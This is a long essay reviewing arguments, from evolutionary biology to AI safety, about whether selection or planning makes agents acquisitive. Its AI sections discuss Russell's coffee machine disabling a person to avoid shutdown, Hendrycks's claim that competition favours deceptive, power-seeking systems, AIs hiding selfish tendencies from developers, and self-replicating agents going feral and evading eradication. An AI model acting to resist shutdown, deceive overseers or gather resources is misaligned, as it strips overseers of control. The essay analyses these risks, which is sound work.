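Alfred Lotka, a biophysicist, began with species competing for the same energy. Those best at capturing it and using it to preserve themselves will become more numerous. This competition alone only moves energy from one species to another. But if some available energy is unused, organisms that can tap it will also spread, increasing the total flow of energy through living things. The same is true of unused matter, since more living matter generally means a greater flow of energy. Even with a fixed amount of matter, the flow can increase if matter passes through the cycle of growth and death more quickly.

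His example of faster turnover was American farming. The annual crop contained about 137 trillion kilocalories, enough for some 105 million people. If farmers could make crops grow twice as fast and harvest them twice a year, the same land could feed twice as many people without holding more plants at any one time. This shows how the flow could increase, but it is an odd example of selection, because the farmers would be increasing the flow on purpose.

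Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to make the flow of energy through the whole system of living things as large as the constraints allow. He argued by deduction and offered no data. Because selection can only work on variants that arise, he claimed that evolution would follow this principle only if suitable variants appeared sooner or later, which he thought probable. Where the energy supply was limited, he expected the organism that used energy most efficiently to have the advantage. He expected competition over new sources only where some energy was still unused. He admitted that the meaning of "compatible with the constraints" still had to be worked out.

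In a second paper that year, *Natural Selection as a Physical Principle*, Lotka argued that the laws of thermodynamics rule out some outcomes but don't determine which of the others will happen, and that selection can help determine this. Sciubba (2011) stresses in *What did Lotka really say?* that Lotka always meant available energy, not energy as such. For example, fish can't live on heat spread evenly through the sea, even though it is energy.

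The physicist Luís Bettencourt goes further than Lotka did, writing in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that the principle must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Only part of it follows from those laws. An organism without energy will die, but one with more energy won't necessarily leave more descendants, because that depends on what it spent to get the energy and how it uses it. Ecologists have since tested the principle in experiments on competing species.

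### Van Valen: a fixed supply

The American biologist Leigh Van Valen assumed nearly the opposite, that living things already use almost all the energy available to them and can gain only at one another's expense.

His best-known evidence came from fossils, which he used in 1973 to plot how many groups of related species survived to each age. On a logarithmic scale, the plots for mammals and for brachiopods (sea animals that look like clams) are nearly straight, as Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* shows. A straight line means that a group that has lasted 20 million years is about as likely to die out in the next million as one that has just appeared. If adaptation made groups steadily safer, the lines should flatten out. Van Valen proposed that they don't because each group's competitors keep adapting too. He called this the Red Queen's hypothesis,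 after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The fossils fit this explanation but don't establish it, because extinction would also be unrelated to age if it came mainly from droughts and eruptions that hit old and new groups alike.

The claim about energy came in later papers. Van Valen, in *Energy and Evolution* (1976), describes a forest in which any sunlight that one plant absorbs is lost to the others, which is why the forest floor is dark. Animals, fungi and microbes compete in turn for the carbon compounds that plants make, and each carbon atom can release its full energy only once. Van Valen divided the energy that an organism or species controls into five parts:

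$$\text{total} = \text{maintenance} + \text{expansion} + \text{structure} + \text{reserves} + \text{waste}.$$

Van Valen equated fitness with expansive energy, the energy left for growth and reproduction. His "third law" of natural selection is that selection maximises the expected amount of this energy. Reserves include food that an animal defends in its territory but isn't yet using. On this account, selection favours larger reserves only if they eventually leave more energy for growth and reproduction.

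Van Valen called everything organisms compete for other than energy a "surrogate resource". A desert plant has far more sunlight than it can use, so it competes for water. He argued that it wouldn't gain more water if that didn't give it more usable energy. The water is very close to an instrumental goal, but the plant doesn't work out what the water is for. Van Valen wrote in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980) that "No unit of evolution chooses a strategy." Instead, plants whose roots found more water left more descendants.

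Van Valen said that the third law follows trivially from his revised concept of natural selection, and it does, because that concept already measures fitness in energy. He gave reasons for measuring it this way. If one grass plant spreads across a field as a single connected plant, and another spreads just as far but breaks into hundreds of pieces, counting individuals makes the second hundreds of times more successful, though the biological difference is trivial. He also pointed to warm-blooded animals, which use energy at several times the rate of cold-blooded animals of the same size. A given food supply therefore supports fewer of them, yet warm-bloodedness evolved at least twice. This is a good reason not to judge success by population size, but it doesn't rule out the usual approach of counting how many offspring an individual leaves compared with its neighbours.

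Van Valen based the assumption of a fixed supply on geochemical studies suggesting that, for much of the history of animal life, carbon from dead organisms had entered the rocks about as fast as it left them. He inferred that worldwide photosynthesis had stayed constant to within a factor of ten. He made exceptions for mass extinctions and for newly colonised places such as young islands, where Lotka's unused energy would still be available. Vermeij and Roopnarine later rejected the assumption that species divide up a fixed supply of resources.

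Even on Van Valen's account, selection doesn't always increase the amount that organisms take. Two species may evolve ways of interfering with each other until both get less energy than they did at first, because either would lose even more by stopping alone. The result also depends on the period one considers. He defined fitness over time as

$$F = \int_0^\infty e(t)\,w(t)\,dt,$$

where $e(t)$ is the expansive energy expected at time $t$ and $w(t)$ is a weight, for which he preferred a slow exponential decline. This has the same form as discounting in economics, though no organism needs to do the calculation. Over short periods, selection favours whatever brings in the most energy on average. Over long periods, avoiding extinction matters more, and a trait that brought in a great deal of energy for a hundred generations may disappear along with the species that had it.

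### Vermeij: power through time

In *The Evolution of Power* (2023), the palaeobiologist Geerat Vermeij argues more broadly that powerful organisms are better at passing on their genes and that increases in power are a defining feature of life's history, as the hosts explain in Big Biology's *How power explains the history of life*. He defines power as energy per unit time and includes mobility, size, speed and strength, according to Publishers Weekly's review. This is the physicist's sense of power, which is narrower than the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

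One of his examples is the Pacific salmon, whose swimming muscles make up 60% of its body mass. In an earlier paper, from 1977, he used fossil shells to argue that sea snails with sturdy, hard-to-open shells became more common during the age of the dinosaurs, as shell-crushing crabs and fish spread. Snails needed more material to build shells that would protect them, and predators needed more force to break those shells.

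Power can also bring benefits that have little to do with survival. In UC Davis' *Geerat Vermeij Discusses New Book ‘The Evolution of Power’*, Vermeij credits power with much of the beauty in nature, because sexual selection often favours things that other organisms find enticing. An animal that takes in more than it needs to survive can use the surplus to attract mates.

Fossils are good evidence that some organisms became more powerful, but much weaker evidence that selection favours more power in general. The strongest animals can become stronger while most living things remain as weak as before, and bacteria are still everywhere. The claim could also become true by definition if anything that helps an organism pass on its genes counts as power.

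### Built-in drives and derived goals

Selection leaves an animal with tendencies that helped its ancestors, such as hunger, a readiness to fight for territory, or an impulse to hide food in autumn. If the animal can want anything, it wants the food itself, rather than wanting descendants and working out that food would help it have them.

The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt showed that such an impulse can depend very little on its purpose. He raised red squirrels in isolation, in cages without soil, on food they could not bury. When he gave them nuts, they had never experienced a winter, yet they scratched at the hard floor, pushed a nut against it with their snouts, and made covering movements over the nut, which remained in plain view.

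A goal derived by reasoning should lapse once it is no longer useful, and Dickinson's test is designed to detect this. Reasoning can also produce new goals. If someone who stores tinned food for emergencies moves to a town where tins are useless but batteries are scarce, the same reasoning will lead them to store batteries, even if nobody in their family has ever done so. An inherited impulse is tied to whatever triggered it in the animal's ancestors, so a squirrel that buries nuts won't start storing a different kind of object just because it has become useful.

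A planner can drop a derived goal in an afternoon, but selection removes a useless impulse only over generations, by replacing one kind of animal with another. Suppose hoarding stops being useful and slows each hoarder's growth by 1%. A variant that doesn't hoard then has roughly the same advantage as in the earlier calculation. Starting from one in a million, it would need about 1,400 generations to make up half the population. If hoarding does no harm, selection won't remove it.

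Built-in drives can have limits. Hunger usually stops when the stomach is full, because ancestors that never stopped eating would have had less time for everything else. People are hard to classify because they have both built-in drives and motives that come from their goals. Our remote ancestors had no money, so a desire for money can't be an inherited response to money itself. It may be part of a plan to pay the rent or an inherited desire for status that is now directed at money, and in many people it is probably both.

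### Hanson's colonists

If selection needs neither goals nor biology, it might also operate in space. The economist Robin Hanson applied it to space travel in his 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He argued that the behaviour of advanced civilisations at the frontier of colonisation might depend mainly on who gets there first, so it might be possible to predict that behaviour without knowing what they want.

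His argument assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that nobody can reserve an unclaimed "oasis" of resources from far away. It also assumes that colonists differ in how long they stay at each oasis, how many ships they launch, and how much they put into making the ships fast, and that new colonies tend to behave like the ones that founded them. Under these assumptions, slow colonists can't catch up with fast ones or stop them, and after many stages the frontier consists of descendants of the fastest.

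This effect can be strong. If colony ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light and stop every ten light years, each journey takes 100 years. Suppose patient colonists live at each stop for 1,000 years before sending out new ships, while hasty ones wait only 100. After 1.1 million years, the patient colonists have advanced 10,000 light years and the hasty ones 55,000. Only hasty colonists then live at the frontier, even if most colonists preferred the patient way of life at the start.

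The "commons" in Hanson's title are the unclaimed resources. Each group gains by burning more of what it has to reach the next oasis before its rivals, though together they waste resources they could have lived on. The same logic applies to Van Valen's species that interfere with each other. But Hanson's model also predicts that fast expansion leaves large quiet regions with vast unused resources, because colonists at the frontier do best by skipping anything that would slow them down.

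Bostrom's self-copying probes also spread through space, but they do so because one agent with no serious rivals has planned it. Hanson's argument requires colonists who compete, differ from one another and pass on their traits. If a founder could give every ship the same unalterable instructions, there would be no differences for selection to act on. But the instructions would have to hold for thousands of stages, and one fast lineage that escaped them could take over the frontier. The argument is therefore strongest when central control is weak, and it supports few conclusions about how people would live behind the frontier.

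### Competition among AI systems

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, imagines two countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure. The other spends less on its citizens and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology, so it grows more powerful and may eventually take over the first. The article grants that AI may have no intrinsic desire to dominate, but people do, and they could bring that desire to a partnership with machines.

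This is a plausible story of how competition could eliminate rivals and leave a resource-gatherer in charge. But two countries are hardly a population, neither has offspring, and a single conquest doesn't build up small differences over many generations. Showing that AI systems would become steadily better at gathering resources would require something closer to Lewontin's conditions.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, tries to supply this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems can meet all three conditions. There will be many of them, and they will differ. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code and designs, and new systems imitate old ones or learn from their output. Some will spread more than others, because companies and armies adopt whatever gives them an advantage over competitors.

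Hendrycks also expects competition to favour systems that take over human jobs, deceive people when it is useful, and gain power, because organisations that refuse to use such systems will fall behind. This could happen even if nobody designs a system to seek power and the first system to do so doesn't reason its way to it. He concludes that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits, and that people could lose control of their future if those agents were also more intelligent than humans.

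Selection among software systems can be fast enough for the argument to work. A 1% advantage would take a long time to matter if each generation were a new commercial release, but advantages in software can be far larger. A system that gained copies at twice its rivals' rate would go from one in a million to half the population in 20 generations.

The claim about traits is harder to defend. A system spreads if people copy it, and they may copy it because it is cheap, obedient and good at arithmetic. Breeders have produced placid cattle in a similar way, so who does the selecting and what they select for matter a great deal. Hendrycks replies that competition limits that choice, since a company that insists on a safer but less effective system may lose its customers. That seems right for some traits, such as speed and the ability to work without supervision. It is less clear for acquiring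 resources, because a company usually wants its software to earn money for the company, not to keep any for itself.

It is also unclear how much of the change in AI systems comes from selection. When a company retrains a model and replaces every running copy, the whole population changes at once because its members have changed. Levins and Lewontin call this kind of change transformational. Selection may still act on the companies, as some go bankrupt and others copy successful rivals. But that selection would spread whatever makes a company successful, and a company can succeed with software that gathers no resources for itself.

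## Third view: acquisitiveness belongs to evolved creatures

If selection made living things acquisitive, a machine that never went through selection may lack the trait. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence in this sense is a means to a goal that has to come from somewhere else.

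Zador and LeCun think that natural selection wired the goals of survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms, and that intelligence spread because it served those goals, as horns and claws did. An engineer can build a machine that plans well but has no hunger, fear or ambition, and it can use its intelligence for whatever goals people give it. People tend to assume that intelligence and a desire for dominance go together, because clever individuals among our primate ancestors gained rank and so had more offspring.

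Zador and LeCun hardly mention resources, but their argument about survival and dominance extends naturally to resource-seeking. Squirrels have an impulse to bury nuts because selection favored it, whereas a program that plans delivery routes has gone through no similar process. Anyone who expects the program to hoard has to explain where the tendency would come from.

### Elephants and orangutans

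Zador and LeCun support their argument with examples from two intelligent species. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

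Male elephants are presumably no cleverer than females, so intelligence can't explain why the males do the fighting. They fight because they have more to gain by winning. This comparison is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a desire for dominance.

It is much weaker evidence about resources, because an agent can lack any desire for dominance and still protect itself and gather what it needs. A female elephant with no interest in rank still spends most of her day finding and eating food. The psychologist Steven Pinker has joked that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes this approvingly in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* (2026), but he adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals.

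The comparison also leaves out the most important case, a planner that did not evolve. Elephants and orangutans both evolved, so their behavior can't show what such a planner would do.

### Darwinian spaces

Zador and LeCun assume AI systems don't go through natural selection. Hendrycks thinks competition between companies is already putting them through it. Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They expressly exclude instrumental convergence from the paper's scope, so they defend the view against the argument from selection but not the argument from planning.

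They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but those conditions are only a minimum. The conditions don't specify where the variation comes from or what decides which variants reproduce, so bacteria in a gut and spaniels bred in a kennel both meet them.

To describe the differences, Boudry and Friederich use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 proposed placing populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of the space is a respect in which a population can be more or less Darwinian, including:

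- how faithfully offspring copy their parents (very faithfully, but with occasional errors, in the clearest cases);
- how smoothly fitness changes when a trait changes slightly;
- how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics and not on luck;
- how far reproduction is the job of specialised parts, such as egg and sperm cells.

A population that does well on all of these is a paradigm case of natural selection, and one that does badly on some is a marginal case. An empire may outgrow its neighbours, but it doesn't have distinct offspring. Most computer viruses make many copies but don't mutate.

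AI systems differ from the paradigm in three ways. Developers borrow ideas from rival firms, so a new system may inherit from many older ones at once. Engineers also redesign large parts of a system in one go, whereas evolution usually proceeds by small changes. Most importantly, people choose which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of what to keep matters more, because a breeder who waits for random mutations can still end up with whatever kind of dog they want.

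Foresight matters because blind selection tends to favour self-protection and resource-gathering, whereas a breeder can select for any trait, even one that would be fatal in the wild, and can end a promising line because it looks likely to cause trouble later. Hendrycks writes in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it does not affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they argue that it strongly affects which traits one should expect. They seem right. Hendrycks needs "natural selection" to include selection by humans when he argues that AI systems undergo it, but to mean only blind selection when he argues that it will make them selfish.

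### What breeders did to animals

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs meet this test, but house cats meet it only partly, since most choose their own mates. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, largely by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and produced those. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. An army could keep complete control over which AI systems it copied and still choose the most lethal ones.

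In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay about the paper, Boudry (2025) admits that breeding has changed animals less than one might think. Cattle, sheep and pigs are more docile than their wild ancestors, but they still fight for their lives at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. He attributes this to instincts inherited from those ancestors, which breeders have suppressed but not removed. If that is correct, AI systems should be easier to make harmless, because they have no wild ancestors.

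That may be true of fear, but it isn't true of appetite. Farmers bred animals that were both easy to handle and quick to gain weight. Meat chickens now have such large appetites that breeders ration the parent birds' feed. Similarly, an investment firm might want trading software that obeys every instruction and is extremely good at accumulating money. People can therefore deliberately breed acquisitive systems, though these would acquire things for their owners.

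Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competition could take the choice away from developers. They point out that aviation became much safer in a competitive market because passengers wanted safe flights, and that nuclear power became safer too. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, which later went bankrupt, partly because of the legal settlements. These examples show that competition needn't reward dangerous products, but customers might not notice a hidden tendency in software the way they notice a plane crash.

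An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide selfish tendencies. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had them, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, whose argument requires selection to build up selfishness gradually. But it fails if the system has an ordinary goal, such as making money for a client, and works out that it will achieve less of that goal if developers replace it. Boudry and Friederich's paper leaves out this argument from planning.

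Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. They find the analogy with livestock too reassuring. Breeders selected cows for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect whether people can control a cow, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely by being smarter than them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have been improving chess computers for decades and that the machines are no harder to control. But a chess computer can only choose moves on a board. Its record shows that ability in one narrow task doesn't create a desire to escape. That isn't enough to support Boudry's conclusion about systems that can write code and use the internet.

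Both sides agree that AI systems should be expected to develop animal-like drives for dominance and self-preservation if they copied themselves without breeders to supervise them, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". Boudry thinks it will probably happen at some point, by accident or through malice, and he supports a ban on self-replicating agents. He also agrees with Müller and colleagues that an imperfect attempt to wipe out such systems would favour the ones best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won permanently.

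### The coffee machine

In 2019, LeCun posted the Scientific American article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange that followed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written a standard AI textbook, made the argument from planning by describing a machine whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch the machine off, and the machine has a button that disables that person. Russell said that the best strategy must include pressing the button, though nobody has given the machine a survival instinct, a desire for power or any emotion.

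Let the coffee be worth 1 and everything else 0, and let $p$ be the chance that the person switches the machine off before it delivers the coffee. The machine's expected reward is $1-p$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever $p$ is greater than zero.

The replies are easier to compare if the model has two more quantities. Let $q$ be the chance that pressing the button leads other people to stop the machine, and let $k$ be a penalty that the designers have attached to pressing it. The expected reward for pressing is then $1-q-k$, and the machine does better by pressing only if

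$$p > q + k.$$

LeCun gave five replies, and each changes the model differently or not at all:

| LeCun's reply | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Once the coffee has arrived, the machine has no reason to protect itself | None before delivery |
| Only very stupid designers would leave out safeguards | Raises *k* |
| Designers could add new terms to the objective later | Raises *k*, if the machine allows the change |
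| Any machine is open to physical attack | Raises *q* |
| A second, specialised machine could defeat the first | Raises *q* |

None of them disputes that the original machine would press the button. LeCun wrote that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people were brilliant enough to build such machines and foolish enough to give them bad objectives. The article had claimed that a machine wouldn't want to take over because it hadn't evolved. In the thread, LeCun defended a different claim, that competent people would prevent the machine from acting on the reasons it had.

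That may still be enough for safety. The reply about delivered coffee is good for any goal that a machine can finish, but keeping an office supplied with coffee is never finished. The reply about safeguards works if the designers foresee what needs a penalty. Russell answered that Facebook, where LeCun worked, had once built its system to maximise clicks and later decided that this was the wrong objective. LeCun said that this was normal and that the company had corrected it. The exchange shows that competent people do choose bad objectives and can replace them when the system doesn't interfere. But a planner that foresaw the change would have a reason to interfere, because afterwards it would achieve less by its present standards.

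Zador questioned whether disabling people would be the machine's best strategy. People might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, so in the model $q$ may easily be larger than $p$. A machine too powerful to be threatened by retaliation could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador is right that a reason to stay switched on needn't be a reason to kill anyone. But a machine that built the force field would be protecting itself without having evolved to do so, and Russell pointed out that people wanted to avoid this too.

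LeCun made two other replies that bear on the argument itself. The first was that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. Otherwise, he argued, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. If he were right, a machine might have a reason to gather resources but hardly act on it. But an orangutan that lives alone would gain little by dominating its neighbours, so it would have little reason to try even if instrumental goals were strong. LeCun also argued in the same thread that laws keep people from stealing by giving them an instrumental goal of avoiding punishment, which would work only if such goals were fairly strong.

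His other reply was that almost no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to do well by some objective, and it then carried out its task without using that objective. This reply answers the argument, because a system that doesn't plan towards a goal can't derive anything from it. But the reply depends on how people build AI systems, not on whether the systems evolved, so it gets weaker as companies build systems that plan.

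The exchange ended without agreement. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who tried to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting a machine's objectives right, while Russell was not. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complains that nobody noticed they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a system learns to seek power, given the objectives it might have.

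Russell's example is about staying switched on, but it also applies to resources. Suppose the machine's battery has a chance $p$ of running out on the way, and a spare would prevent this. If the spare takes little effort to get, the machine has a reason to get one. A penalty for harming people wouldn't change that, and few designers would want to forbid taking a spare. The calculation is the same whether or not the machine evolved, but it gives the machine a reason to take only one spare.

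### Two meanings of "goal"

In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry thinks the argument from planning depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". He says that an evolved creature's goals are drives that stay with it in every situation and belong to a self that it tries to preserve, while a computer program's "goals" are narrow targets that apply only in a particular context. His favourite example is again a chess program, which never resists being switched off just before checkmate, even though it can't win if it is unplugged.

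This is a fair answer to the claim, which Russell once made in an interview, that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself and will act on it. A chess program doesn't represent itself, the plug or the person reaching for it. But the coffee machine represents the person who might switch it off, and it presses the button for that reason. The only sense of self it needs is a prediction that the coffee won't arrive if it stops.

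Boudry proposes that designers make every goal conditional, so that a system pursues it only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. The coffee model shows why this is harder than it sounds. One way to make the machine accept being switched off is to give it a reward $v$ when that happens. If it leaves the button alone, its expected reward becomes

$$(1-p) + pv,$$

compared with 1 for pressing. If $v$ is less than 1, the machine still presses the button. If $v$ is more than 1, it would rather be off than deliver the coffee, and it has a reason to provoke someone into switching it off. It is indifferent only when $v$ is exactly 1. If the café might be closed, so that the machine would succeed only with probability $s$, the right value is $s$, and the designers would have to adjust the reward whenever the machine's prospects changed.

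Boudry also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. This is better because pressing the button would then earn nothing, so the machine would leave it alone as long as it had some chance of delivering the coffee. But it is hard to define resistance, since the machine might take a route that avoids people or talk them out of switching it off. The rule also doesn't cover resources, so a machine that never resists shutdown can still collect spare batteries.

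Boudry has described a kind of goal that would weaken the argument, at least for self-preservation, but he hasn't shown that AI systems will have such goals. He writes that goals "should always be" conditional and that building a machine to resist its makers would be foolish, which is close to LeCun's reply about safeguards. A reader of the essay on Human Progress objected that developers train modern systems rather than writing goals into them directly, so what a system learns to pursue may differ from what they specified. Boudry regards apparent resistance to shutdown in existing systems as role-play, a claim that experiments could test.

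In the same discussion he offers a counterexample, an intelligent drone instructed to find a target and blow itself up. He says it has no instinct for self-preservation and won't have one unless somebody programs it. That is true, but the argument from planning predicts that even without that instinct, a drone capable of planning would set out with enough fuel and avoid crashing before it reached the target, then destroy itself on arrival.

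In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further than Boudry. He thinks a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and on the surroundings and could fail at any time. The article concludes that self-preservation can't be a subgoal and has to be the core goal. That may be right about caring, but a system can pursue something without caring about it in this sense. A person who no longer values life for its own sake may stay alive to bring up a child.

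Boudry grants that a system able to take over the world against human resistance would need long-term plans and stable aims, and that we could reasonably say it had genuine goals. He denies only that greater intelligence would produce such goals automatically. This greatly narrows his disagreement with Russell, whose argument is about machines that already have an objective and plan to achieve it.

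The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a different objection to the coffee example. She told Quanta Magazine that if she asked someone for a cup of coffee, they wouldn't start trying to accumulate all the resources in the world. That's true, but they would probably take some money with them, because even a small goal can require some resources.

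## Fourth view: it depends on the goal and on what acquisition costs

People who hold the fourth view agree that resources are useful for a great many goals, but they don't think anyone can predict what an agent will gather, or how much, without knowing its particular goals and what it would have to give up. Whether the agent evolved or was built matters little to them. They think a lot of resource-seeking is like going out for a cup of coffee. The buyer needs a few pounds, and a few more would help if the price had gone up, but a million would make almost no difference.

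### Money and bank robbery

Bostrom infers that agents will pursue something because it is useful for their goals. Thorstad thinks this inference needs more support than it has received, and so does the further claim that they will pursue it in ways that would permanently disempower humanity. Claims about usefulness consider one goal at a time, but agents usually have several. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He might bend these scruples occasionally, but he wouldn't drop them for a large gain.

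Pursuing some of a resource also doesn't imply pursuing all of it. Thorstad hopes to get paid every month, as most people do. Far fewer people would seek wealth if it greatly harmed others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. People expect they would fail if they tried, but most also find the prospect unappealing.

Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank because nothing in its utility function weighs against it. Omohundro's example and Thorstad's are each correct for the agent described, so the dispute is about which of the two an advanced artificial agent would resemble. Thorstad points out that an agent can have slightly wrong goals, such as caring a little too much about people drinking green tea, without being dangerous. To threaten humanity, it would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that an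 achievable amount of it outweighed that harm. He calls the second possibility "rapid swamping".

Swamping depends on whether the other goal has an upper limit. Suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at minus one billion. It will reject a plan that disempowers humanity for half a billion extra paperclips, but accept one that offers two billion. If the agent had no use for more than a million paperclips, no number of them could outweigh its aversion to disempowering humanity.

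Thorstad doubts that the known failures of AI training show goals going this badly wrong. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples often rely on very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise the objection, but weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task, because being able to explain why an act is wrong doesn't guarantee not doing it.

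### Weighing the whole choice

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the version of the power-seeking argument that Thorstad criticises, but he agrees that more work is needed to get from the claim that power is useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he says he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier writing. An agent can have some incentive to seek power and a stronger incentive not to.

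Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal about 10 million dollars by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances ($A$, for ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing ($I$, for inhibition), how bad it would be to fail ($F$), and how satisfied she is with her present life ($S$). If $p$ is her chance of success, one can write the condition for stealing roughly as

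$$p(A - I) - (1-p)F > S.$$

Suppose that $A$ is 60, $I$ is 20, $F$ is 50 and $S$ is 10. At even odds, the left side is $20 - 25 = -5$, so she stays honest. If her chance of success were 95%, the left side would be $38 - 2.5 = 35.5$, and she would steal. If she disliked stealing enough to make $I$ equal to 60, she wouldn't steal even if she were certain to succeed, although the money would be as useful to her as in the other two cases.

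### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises an earlier difficulty, about what it means to say that resources help with a goal at all. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources promotes them.
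3. Therefore, almost whatever its goals are, such an agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the first premise but argues against the second. The obvious definition of "promote" is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline, but philosophers have found it hard to choose the baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. Yet a job applicant who is certain to get the job unless they pester the department promotes their goal by doing nothing.

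Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, had proposed that an action promotes a goal only in contrast with some other action. In terms of probability, doing $x$ rather than $y$ promotes goal $G$ if and only if

$$P(G \mid x) > P(G \mid y).$$

The second premise is then incomplete until someone specifies the alternative. If the alternative is to acquire nothing, the premise is very plausible, but an agent with that reason is dangerous only if it has no third option. Sharadin gives the example of a man called Brett who, whatever his goals, has a reason to eat people rather than poison. This doesn't make Brett dangerous, because he can eat other things, such as a sandwich. If the alternative is to acquire a moderate amount, the conclusion would be worrying, but the premise is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely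 to get it with one dollar as with a million.

Arbital uses a comparison of plane tickets to make a similar point, that a strategy should be compared with the best alternative and not just with doing nothing. Sharadin shows that the phrase "almost whatever its goals" is plausible when acquiring resources is compared with acquiring none, but the danger comes from preferring extreme amounts to a moderate amount. That seems right, though it doesn't rule out danger from an agent whose goal does benefit from extreme amounts, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible.

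Sharadin has two replies about open-ended goals like that one. First, a claim about superintelligent agents in general requires showing that most of them would have such goals, and he cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument against this. Second, he distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not go after them. Acquiring an extreme amount is harder than acquiring a moderate amount and can fail in worse ways, so even an agent that wants digits of pi might calculate more of them by seeking fewer resources. The second reply is stronger because it applies whatever the goal is, but it depends on the difficulty and risk of acquisition, which could both decrease.

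Sharadin also considers a definition on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. On this definition, counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but getting another dollar doesn't. This version of the argument is less convincing, because filling the tank for a drive to Edinburgh is an ordinary means to an end even though it doesn't by itself bring the driver any closer. If the comparison includes the journey that the petrol makes possible, it should also include the extra sand that someone with more money could count.

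### Goals that limit gathering

The simplest limit on resource-seeking is a goal that can be fully met. Suppose a system needs 20 units of fuel to finish its task and already has 20. If both numbers are certain and the system has no other goal, a 21st unit adds nothing and isn't worth even slight effort or risk. For some goals, a surplus is harmful. Sharadin mentions the goal of belonging to the middle class, which a person could fail to meet by getting too rich.

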